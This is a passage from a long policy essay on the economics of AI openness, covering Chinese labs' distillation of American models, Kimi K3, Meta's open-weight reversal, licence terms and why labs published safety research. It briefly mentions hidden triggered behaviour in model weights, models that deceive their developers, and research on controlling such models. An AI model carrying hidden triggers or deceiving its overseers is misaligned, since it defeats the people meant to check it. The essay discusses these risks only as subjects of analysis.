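| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | $1.3–$3.3 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290–720 billion | $2.9–$7.2 million |

For comparison, Lambert and his colleagues used 20 billion tokens of example answers to train Olmo 3, an open American model. Lambert judged that MiniMax and Moonshot had bought enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of their training, but that DeepSeek's purchases would have a negligible effect on its next model. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, so even the amount DeepSeek bought could matter if the company chose its prompts well. But much of what DeepSeek bought was grading and politically safe answers to sensitive questions, which would add little to a model's general ability.

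Lambert does not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs' progress, and he expects it to matter less over time. His main reason is the growth of reinforcement learning, the method behind R1. This method adjusts the probabilities that a model assigned to its own answers, so the model in training has to write those answers itself. A teacher model can supply the questions, the student's starting examples or the grades, but not these answers, and writing them takes most of the computing power.

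In *How distillation is used today*, written after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Lambert writes that the main benefit of distillation comes at the start. A lab entering a field where American models are far ahead, such as research physics, can buy good answers to a set of problems and use them to get its own model going, before a long programme of filtering and reinforcement learning. He also reports that open American projects often got worse results from the strongest teacher model than from a smaller one, and that their researchers struggled to predict which teacher would work.

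This evidence is limited because the open projects Lambert cites have less money and fewer staff than Alibaba, which may have learned to make better use of strong teacher models. Lambert also builds open models and could be harmed by rules against distillation. However, he concedes that Chinese labs extract reasoning from closed models and train on it, which he says is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude.

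Epoch AI's position is between Lambert's and the agencies'. Its guess, described earlier, is that distillation cuts the computing power needed several-fold. It estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so that saving would not close the gap. Its evidence includes the models distilled from R1 and also Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training recipe, so Epoch treats the factor of six as an upper bound on the saving.

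A saving in computation can be turned into months with the formula for a rival's spending given earlier. A rival with a fixed budget *K* matches a model of cost *C* once catch-up progress, at *r* times a year, has brought the requirement down to *K*. If distillation divides the requirement by a further factor *s*, the rival gets there when *C* × *r*^(−*L*) / *s* = *K*, which is sooner by

log *s* / log *r* years.

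| Saving from distillation, *s* | *r* = 3 | *r* = 10 | *r* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2.8 months |
| 3× | 12 months | 5.7 months | 4.4 months |
| 5× | 17.6 months | 8.4 months | 6.4 months |

With *r* between 10 and 20, a saving of three to five times is equivalent to four to eight months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so on this calculation they would trail by about a year without distillation, which makes Amodei's claim plausible. But the calculation probably exaggerates the effect of distillation. It assumes that computing power is the rival's only constraint, and the estimates of *r* already include models whose makers used distillation, so the calculation counts part of the saving twice. It also takes a saving that Epoch inferred mostly from smaller models and applies it to the whole cost of a frontier model, including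 the reinforcement learning that Lambert says distillation cannot replace.

The timing of the lag doesn't settle the matter. If large-scale distillation began in late 2024 and was the core of the Chinese strategy, one might expect the lag to have shrunk since then. Most of the best open models are Chinese, and in the analysis of 17 benchmarks described earlier, the lag of open models was shortest in January 2025 and has since grown. But Epoch finds that the gap in training computation has also grown somewhat, and distillation may have kept the lag from growing faster.

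In November, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It is the best public evidence of how common it is for Chinese developers to train on American models' output. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and translated them to make 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appealed to labs short of chips because they could pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times. Government documents encouraged companies to distil models so that factories could run AI cheaply, but did not tell them to use American ones.

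These records show that Chinese developers routinely use American models, but not how much they benefit. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy rests largely on the scale of the campaigns, which is better evidence of how hard the labs tried than of how much they gained. Distillation has probably saved the Chinese labs some months, mostly on particular skills such as coding, but the public evidence does not show that it is the main reason they have kept up.

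### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model, and it took first place on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. It finished ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, according to The Information. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* counts 37 days between the launches of Fable 5 and K3, and seven between GPT-5.6 Sol and K3. Taken at face value, those results would cut the imitation lag from four months to about one.

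The analysis rejects that reading and argues for measuring the gap more carefully. Arena's votes are also a weak guide, as crowd workers' ratings of ChatGPT's imitators were in 2023. Interconnects adds that Chinese labs tune their models to public benchmarks more than American labs do, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Earlier in the year Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, said that the gap between Chinese and American AI might be widening.

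Within a week of the release, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale to build K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that he had offered no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said K3 challenged the belief that Chinese open models advance only by learning from American ones.

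The dates count against this accusation. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department restricted it, fearing that foreign military intelligence would use it, and Anthropic responded by disabling it worldwide. Moonshot therefore had much less than 37 days to collect answers, train on them and finish a model of K3's size. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably played no part in K3. The older accusation is stronger, because Anthropic had reported millions of Moonshot's exchanges with earlier Claude models five months before K3 appeared.

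American officials nonetheless threatened investigations and sanctions. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual-property theft, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out that no detailed American safety standards existed yet. China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models in their research and training, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. The ministry did not name the companies in that statement, but distilling Chinese models would be easy, since anyone can download them and run them without an account.

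### The July letter and Anthropic's answer

By late July, reports suggested that some officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, eight days after K3, technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged the government to promote open-weight models instead. Fortune counted 25 signers at the launch, including Palantir. Meta also signed. By 2 August the letter had 235 signers, including Amazon, the Linux Foundation and the startup investor Y Combinator, and Microsoft closed the list at more than 270.

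On safety, the letter argued that closed models can also fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot see, so relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It said open weights let many researchers look for flaws and build safeguards. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, was surprised that the letter also defended distillation as a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation.

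Most of the prominent signers gain when other people run AI models. Nvidia sells the chips, and Microsoft and Amazon rent them out. In Teece's terms, these are complementary assets that become more valuable as models get cheaper. Amazon signed even though it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. The signers may believe the safety argument, but they also had a commercial reason to sign.

OpenAI signed the letter some days after the launch, although it had complained about distillation since February. The two positions were compatible because the letter defended legitimate distillation and left open what counted as misappropriation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness, and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. The company had not explained how open models would fit into the framework.

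Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July it published a statement by Amodei, *Our position on open-weights models*, denying that it had ever sought a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. He argued that a ban on American use of Chinese weights would do nothing about a model trained in secret for the Chinese army, and would not stop criminals, because they were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

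Amodei instead asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the letter that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. He wanted tests before release to decide that question.

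David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who saw this kind of proposal as regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic does have a lot to gain, since two of its three measures, the restrictions on chips and on distillation, would make its models more expensive to match. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese weights would also protect American AI companies, but said this had never been his goal.

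The testing proposal would affect open and closed models differently, even if all models took the same test. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous in biology, its developer can add filters, monitor how customers use it and still sell it. A developer that wants to publish weights has few such remedies, so a test with a fixed pass mark could permit the closed model and block the open one. Amodei answers that the evidence should decide such outcomes, and he mentions research on ways to make open weights safer. Tests would also apply to Meta and Nvidia well before Moonshot, since a global scheme would need China to agree. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

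### Meta closes its best model, then opens it

Meta moved away from open weights on 8 April 2026, when it announced Muse Spark, the first product of the Superintelligence Labs it had formed in 2025, and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the decision a clean break from Llama, whose latest versions had received a middling response. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark led some health and image tests but fell short in coding and long tasks. Mark Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would later include open models, so the decision was less final than some headlines implied.

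On 5 August Meta launched an improved version, Muse Spark 1.2, which was also closed. Five days later it promised to release that model's weights and published those of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and runs on a laptop. Zuckerberg published an essay the same day arguing, according to Fortune's summary, that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that Washington should support American open models because they were needed to compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot.

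Meta kept the promise on 15 October, when it released the model announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta gave it extra safety training before the release. It can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers working together, each with 512 gigabytes of memory. By contrast, K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. In 2024 Zuckerberg had cited Apple's control over Meta's apps as a reason to support open AI, but in 2026 Meta promoted its open model as software for Apple's machines.

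The average lag between closed and open models cannot explain this sequence. The lag grew slightly between late 2025 and May 2026, which if anything would have made secrecy slightly more valuable, yet Meta opened its best model. Other things changed much more between April and August.

Meta's position relative to other open developers was one of them. In April Meta could hope to sell Muse Spark as a rival to the best closed models. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* interprets the closed launch as an attempt to chase OpenAI and Anthropic. By August anyone could download K3, which had beaten the best American models on a prominent coding ranking. Coding had been a weak spot for Meta. The lead that mattered for Meta was its own over free models, not that of the closed frontier as a whole, and by August it was probably close to zero.

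Companies were also facing a surge in the cost of running AI and wanted more control over the models they used, according to Constellation Research. Chinese open models offered low cost and control, but some buyers did not trust them. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* explains that having a model's weights is not enough to prove that it contains no hidden behaviour that a trigger could activate, although Sequoia, a venture investor, does not allege that any Chinese model does. An American model of similar ability would attract customers with that worry. Few American companies were offering one, and OpenAI's gpt-oss was a year old.

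The third change was in policy. Washington had spent July arguing about Chinese open models, and Meta had signed the industry letter. Zuckerberg's essay came with requests to the government, and Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes it as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied for help against distillation. Being the main American supplier of open weights gave Meta an argument against restricting them. According to Patience's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026), Meta also saw open models as a way onto people's computers and phones, which it does not control.

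These motives are hard to separate because K3, the letter and Meta's promise all came within four weeks. In terms of the disclosure rule, K3 reduced what Meta could earn by keeping Muse Spark closed, while suspicion of Chinese models raised what it could gain by opening an American one. A rival's free release therefore contributed to Meta's reversal, but this effect doesn't show up in the average lag, which stayed steady.

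Meta also delayed and restricted its release, publishing the weights 71 days after the closed launch under a licence with what it calls "limited commercial terms". Lambert reports that hosting companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement, and that products must carry the label "Built with Muse". These terms reach far more companies than Llama 2's did and are aimed at firms that earn money by running the model for others.

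### What each company sells

The table sets out what the main developers release and where their money comes from. The licence terms are from Lambert's October 2026 lecture.

| Company | Open weights | What it keeps closed | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, under a permissive licence | Its best models | Subscriptions and API access |
| Anthropic | None | All Claude models | Subscriptions and API access |
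| Google | Gemma 4, under a permissive licence | Gemini | Advertising and cloud services |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer (permissive), Muse Spark Open (restricted) | Training data | Advertising |
| Nvidia | Nemotron, with much of its training data | Part of the data | Chips |
| Alibaba | Many Qwen models, under a permissive licence | Some of its strongest models | Online retail and cloud services |
| DeepSeek | Its main models, under a permissive licence | Training data | API access |
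| Moonshot | Kimi K3, with a revenue threshold | Training data | Subscriptions and API access |
| MiniMax | M3, with a revenue threshold | Training data | Apps and API access |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5.3, with a security condition for the largest users | Training data | API access and business contracts |

Among the American companies, openness closely tracks the source of income. Anthropic and OpenAI make their money by selling access to their best models and release none of them. Nvidia is the most open because every company that trains or runs a model might buy its chips, so it benefits from publishing data that others can train on. Google is in between: it has loosened its terms for small models, replacing an older Gemma licence that let it restrict use remotely, but Gemini, which brings customers to its cloud, remains closed.

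Late entry to the market, rather than income, explains why the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax give away models they also sell access to. In 2025 DeepSeek wanted to get noticed and to reassure customers who did not want to send data to China, and those reasons apply to Moonshot and MiniMax too. R1's success also set an example. Baidu, which had defended closed models, opened its ERNIE 4.5 model and named DeepSeek as a reason, according to Epoch AI. But *m*, the value of a month's lead, grows as a late entrant wins customers abroad.

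### Are the Chinese labs closing?

If that explanation is right, successful Chinese labs should become less open, and there are early signs of this. Epoch AI wrote in April that Alibaba was moving further towards closed releases. Alibaba can sell its best models through its large cloud business, and it already sold Qwen3-Max, one of its strongest models of 2025, only as a service. It continued to publish other Qwen models under a permissive licence, so the move concerns its strongest models.

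Licences have changed more clearly. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June under the permissive MIT licence, but GLM-5.3 followed in August under a custom licence that requires a security review above a $10 billion threshold. Kimi K3's licence sets the same $20 million threshold for hosting companies as Muse Spark Open's, and requires the largest products built on the model to display its name. MiniMax asks for a separate agreement above $20 million a year.

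K3's size makes the restriction on hosts more important than it would be for a small model. Few customers own enough hardware to run 2.8 trillion weights, so most will pay someone else to host the model. If any cloud company could host K3 freely, Moonshot would pay for training while larger companies with more chips took the revenue. This is Teece's problem of the innovator without complementary assets, and Moonshot responds by keeping a claim on the hosting revenue while giving researchers and small firms the weights.

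DeepSeek is the main counterexample, since it still used the MIT licence in October 2026. Its August price increase suggests it wanted more revenue from customers, but it did not restrict the weights to get it. Most Chinese labs still publish models near the top of their range, and several now reserve part of the income. How well they can enforce this is uncertain. Lambert notes that earlier requirements to display a model's name have mostly not stuck, and courts have not yet tested many of these licences.

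## Why labs published safety research, 2016–2024

Labs protect their weights and methods because rivals could profit from them. Safety research looked like an exception, and for years people inside and outside the labs expected it to stay public as other work became secret.

In 2016 Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest AI research, and OpenAI, then less than a year old, had put openness in its name. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) described disagreement about openness both inside and outside the field of AI safety. Krakovna thought people were right to fear that a few developers would control very powerful AI, and asked which parts of the research should be open and which closed.

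### Openness about safety and openness about capabilities

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest early answer in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished between openness about a developer's code, scientific results, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, each of which has different effects.

Bostrom's main worry about publishing code and science was that it would make the race to build advanced AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the leader's lead shrinks. He imagined safety work that takes six months and can begin only once the rest of a system is finished. A developer nine months ahead can do that work and still finish first, but one four months ahead has to skip it or lose the lead. A developer with a small lead faces the same choice over a safety measure that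 makes its system run a hundred times slower. The more developers are near the front, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards.

Cheap replication shortens a lab's lead, as publication does. A lab that accepts Bostrom's argument therefore has reason to protect its remaining lead, although secrecy extends that lead by fewer months than before.

Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. Developers get quicker and clearer feedback on what a system can do than on whether it is safe, so they fool themselves more easily about safety and outside checks help more there. Outsiders may also be more willing than a company to work on safety, since the benefits of safety go to everybody. He was less sure about announcing what a system can do, which helps governments prepare but may also speed up the race to develop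 AI.

He also considered a lab that starts open and closes later. Its early papers would do little harm, because the knowledge would have spread anyway by the time AI became dangerous. But because the lab could close at any time, its openness would not be a credible promise to share the benefits of AI. OpenAI moved from open to closed in roughly this way between its founding and GPT-4.

### When publishing helps attackers

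Safety research can also teach people how to cause harm. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined this problem in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, after the debate over GPT-2, in which OpenAI's critics had argued by analogy with computer security. There, publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the software's maker can usually write a fix within weeks and distribute it online, and because attackers might well have found the flaw themselves.

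Publishing a flaw is riskier in fields where the flaw is hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse often poses the same problem. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

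In their framework, publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 hostile groups could discover a method alone and 50 could not use it even after reading about it. Publication then helps the other 40. If cheaper computing enables 30 more groups to use the method, publication helps 70, unless it also lets more groups discover the method alone. A lab deciding whether to publish a method faces the same uncertainty about its commercial rivals.

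The zone also depends on what the lab publishes. A new insight mostly helps skilled groups, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help groups that could not pay to train a model.

Shevlane and Dafoe rejected the excuse that someone else would soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Their position conflicts with the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI partly relied on when it released gpt-oss in 2025.

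One paper tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. It did not weigh the wider benefits of open science, so its conclusion is not a general argument for secrecy.

Publishing some safety research can do more harm than good. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake-news generator Grover, found that fake articles were harder to detect if a forger first used the detector to discard the ones it caught. Giving everyone the detector would therefore help forgers too. The balance is better for research on preventing accidents, because a published fix goes into the AI system itself and a careless developer only has to adopt it.

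### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

OpenAI committed to sharing safety work in its 2018 Charter. The company published most of its research at the time, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing while "increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". It also promised to drive the adoption of safety research by other developers.

OpenAI correctly predicted that it would publish less, but it was wrong about the main reason, which for GPT-4 was competition. In its Charter, OpenAI also pledged to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building highly autonomous AI first. Bostrom had argued that developers would be less tempted to cut corners if they expected to gain from a rival's success. The principles OpenAI adopted in April 2026, set out in Altman's *Our principles* (2026), do not mention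 publishing research. They also omit the pledge, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026).

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, sorted its research into three areas in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). "Capabilities" work makes models better at any task. "Alignment capabilities" work develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work and includes research into what happens inside a model. Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Withholding such work also protects a business, so the policy alone does not show which motive mattered more.

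Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is better evidence of a safety motive. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of selling it. It began releasing Claude after the public state of the art had moved closer to the model. This is one of the few cases in which a lab has said that rivals catching up made it more willing to release something, though the release was paid access.

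In his notes *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak objected that the company's essay on its AI safety views ignored the incentives pushing founders, funders and employees to go faster, and he asked why other labs would pay attention to published safety work. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the essay, a commenter worried that the company's approach would speed up the AI race. The commenter had heard from an employee that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front in capabilities but not lead.

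### What a lab gains and risks by publishing

Labs also have selfish reasons to publish safety research, and hiring may be the most dependable. Bostrom noted that AI researchers like to work where they can publish because papers build their reputations, and that the best young researchers have the most to gain. Publishing also lets managers compare their teams' work with outside research.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines companies' reasons for doing safety research. A good safety record attracts customers and staff. Companies also benefit from inventing tests that regulators later adopt. A company's engineers know its systems best, but the company can also design a test that looks strict and is easy to pass.

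OpenAI promised in its Charter to pursue rivals' adoption of its safety research. Matuschak's question is about *q*, the term in the disclosure rule for how much that adoption lowers the chance of a rival's accident. If other labs ignore a published method, *q* is zero and the publishing lab benefits only through recruitment and reputation.

The drawbacks of publishing safety research vary between projects. A paper on resisting attacks may help attackers, and one on training may help competitors. Evidence that a company's own models deceive people can bring new regulation. It can also increase the risk of a negligence ruling if the models later cause harm, because the company knew about the problem. Writing a paper also takes work that earns nothing directly.

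A lab loses little of its lead by publishing studies of what individual parts of a model do, so even a small benefit justifies publishing them. It can lose much more by publishing training methods, and the most influential safety paper of the period was about a training method.

### InstructGPT: a safety method that customers wanted

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. In March 2022 OpenAI's alignment team explained how it had applied the method to GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

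1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
3. GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

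The reward model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). If a contractor preferred answer A to answer B, training lowers

−log σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)),

where σ is the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses for its index. When A scores one point more than B, the model is predicting a 73 percent chance that a person will prefer A. That is about how often two contractors agreed with each other.

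In the third step, the team raised the average value of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)] + γ log π(*t*).

π is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, π₀ is the probability from the model produced in step 1, and *t* is a passage of ordinary training text. The β term penalises the model for moving far from the step 1 model, which stops it from finding odd answers that the reward model scores too highly. The γ term rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well, and the team added it because RLHF alone had lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests. They called such a drop an "alignment tax", and wanted it low so that developers would have no reason to prefer a more capable but less well-behaved model.

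OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, 21 percent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 percent of GPT-3's.

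InstructGPT's safety results were mixed. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it was no less biased. When the prompt asked for toxic language, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Much of the improvement was therefore in following instructions, which paying customers want but which also helps people with bad intentions.

The method was also cheap. The first and third steps for the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. If training GPT-3 cost the estimated $4 million, those two steps cost around $70,000, excluding contractors and experiments.

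### Did the paper help rivals?

OpenAI kept InstructGPT's weights and its customers' prompts private, but it published the training procedure and the amounts of data and computing used. ChatGPT, launched eight months after the InstructGPT paper, used almost the same method, so anyone could read roughly how the company had turned a text predictor into its most successful product.

Other researchers quickly used InstructGPT. In April 2022, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* tested InstructGPT models and proposed training on written comments instead of rankings. On one small task, removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest InstructGPT model scored 35.6 percent, slightly below the largest GPT-3 model's 38.5 percent. By 2025, the InstructGPT paper had about 13,000 citations.

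Meta used RLHF for Llama 2 in 2023. According to the Llama 2 paper, Meta started training its reward models partly on human judgements that OpenAI and Anthropic had published. Meta had learned from the published work what data it needed, but it still had to pay for more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own.

Anthropic and DeepMind were probably above the Goldilocks zone and learned little from the InstructGPT paper. Some DeepMind researchers had helped to invent the method, and Amanda Askell, a co-author of the paper, had already moved to Anthropic, which trained its first Claude that same spring. Meta and the later Chinese developers more likely fell inside the zone and benefited from the paper, because they could run the method but lacked OpenAI's evidence that a small amount of tuning could please users more than a hundredfold increase in model size.

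Even these followers had other ways to learn the method. ChatGPT's popularity would have led them to look for it, and the 2017 paper was public. They could also skip much of the work by buying answers from a model OpenAI had already trained this way, as the Stanford group did for Alpaca. Nobody has measured the effect of the later paper, but it probably saved the followers some months and the closest competitors almost none.

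The disclosure rule explains why OpenAI could afford that in 2022. We can generously assume that the paper shortened OpenAI's lead by six months and, as in the earlier GPT-3 calculation, count all the company's revenue as profit from the lead.

| Year | OpenAI's revenue | Most that a month's lead could earn | Cost of losing six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $30 million | $2.5 million | $15 million |
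| 2023 (forecast) | $200 million | $17 million | $100 million |
| 2024 (forecast) | $1 billion | $83 million | $500 million |

In 2022, better hiring alone might have made up for what OpenAI lost by publishing. By 2024, the same paper would have needed over thirty times the benefit. The table slightly understates the loss from publishing in 2022, because some of the lost months would have come later, when they were worth more. But it is consistent with OpenAI going from a detailed paper in 2022 to silence about GPT-4 while caring just as much about safety.

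### Constitutional AI

Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022. RLHF needs people to judge thousands of answers, some of them disturbing. In Constitutional AI, the developers write a list of principles and the model does much of the judging. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers to match the principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Those choices replace human judgements of harmlessness in training the reward model. The developers then use the reward model for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

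Anthropic said that the method would not have been possible without the earlier work on RLHF, which OpenAI and DeepMind had published. Anthropic published its own addition, which others then took up. In 2023 Google researchers reported that training a summarising model on AI judgements worked about as well as training it on human ones.

Constitutional AI also lowers replication costs directly. Human judgements are among the larger expenses of the later training stages, and any developer can use the published method to replace many of them. Anthropic acknowledged that such techniques were often "economically valuable", but it was not yet selling Claude to the public in 2022, so the value of its lead, *m*, was close to zero, as it had been for OpenAI with GPT-2. A good paper also helped an unknown company attract staff.

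Some people in the field doubted that RLHF was safety research, since it made products more profitable. Anthropic argued that it was, because later safety methods depend on RLHF, more honest models can help with safety research, and developers will invest more in safety if it makes their models more valuable. The third argument is the strongest answer to Matuschak's question about whether other labs would listen. Rivals adopted RLHF widely because it made their models sell better. But a method that spreads for this reason also lets rivals sell better products sooner, which is the spillover Bostrom had warned about. For such methods, a high *q* comes with a large loss of lead.

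### Counting the papers

Two studies have counted what the labs published. Delaney and colleagues looked for papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites, as well as a preprint site for titles containing safety terms, and accepted papers whose first author worked at one of the companies. They sorted the 80 papers they found into categories, one per paper, and used a language model to check their choices. The reasons in the table's last two columns summarise their analysis.

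| Kind of research | Papers | Why a lab would do it | Why a lab might keep it private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | Makes products more helpful | Competitors' products improve too |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | Attracts researchers, may lead to better models | Progress could invite rules that require it |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Prevents embarrassing failures | Attackers learn what they have to beat |
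| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators | A failed test damages the company's reputation |
| Five smaller categories | 11 | Varies | Evidence of deception could bring legal trouble |

The largest category, research on human feedback, is also the most useful to competitors. If labs had published only safety work that didn't help competitors, there would probably be far fewer papers on human feedback. Labs presumably did more of this research because it was profitable, so they had more to publish. The count excludes unpublished work and findings that appeared in other forms, so it doesn't measure the fraction the labs withheld.

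Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values may explain its focus on them better than commercial pressure does. They found no papers on controlling models that might be working against their developers, and none on the dangers of many AI systems interacting. They found none on the second topic partly because their search missed relevant DeepMind work whose titles lacked the right words.

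Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched much more broadly for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collecting 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers had authors at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities, and came from OpenAlex, a public database, and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. An AI model used to sort the papers classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, including work on products already in use, which Delaney and colleagues had left out.

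| | Safety and reliability | Other generative AI | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 383 | 2,157 | 15% |
| Universities | 795 | 6,104 | 12% |

The companies thus devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety than the universities did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each had far more citations for safety papers than any of the six universities, even though the database omitted the InstructGPT paper, whose 13,000 citations would have increased OpenAI's total for all its research by almost three-quarters.

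Strauss and colleagues were more critical of what the companies studied. After dividing credit between institutions, they found that only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers concerned high-stakes uses and risks such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The companies hold the records of how people use their products, but publishing evidence of harm could expose them to lawsuits and regulation. Replication cost does not explain why companies publish so little of this research, since a study showing that a chatbot misleads patients would not help anyone build a better chatbot.

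The number of generative AI papers from the institutions that Strauss and colleagues studied seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may have held research back for competitive reasons, and that its shift from pure research to building the Gemini product also contributed. The count includes papers of every kind, so it does not show whether labs were also publishing less safety research. Most reports of labs deliberately withholding safety research, known as safety hoarding, came after 2024.

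### Sharing without publishing

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House that were not legally binding. They agreed to share information about managing AI risks, including good safety practices and attempts to get around safeguards, with other companies, governments, academics and civil society. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights from theft. The American government was thus asking for openness about safety and secrecy about weights, much as Bostrom's analysis would suggest.

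Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body meant to advance safety research, identify good practices and share knowledge with governments and researchers. That October the Forum and several charitable donors announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024.

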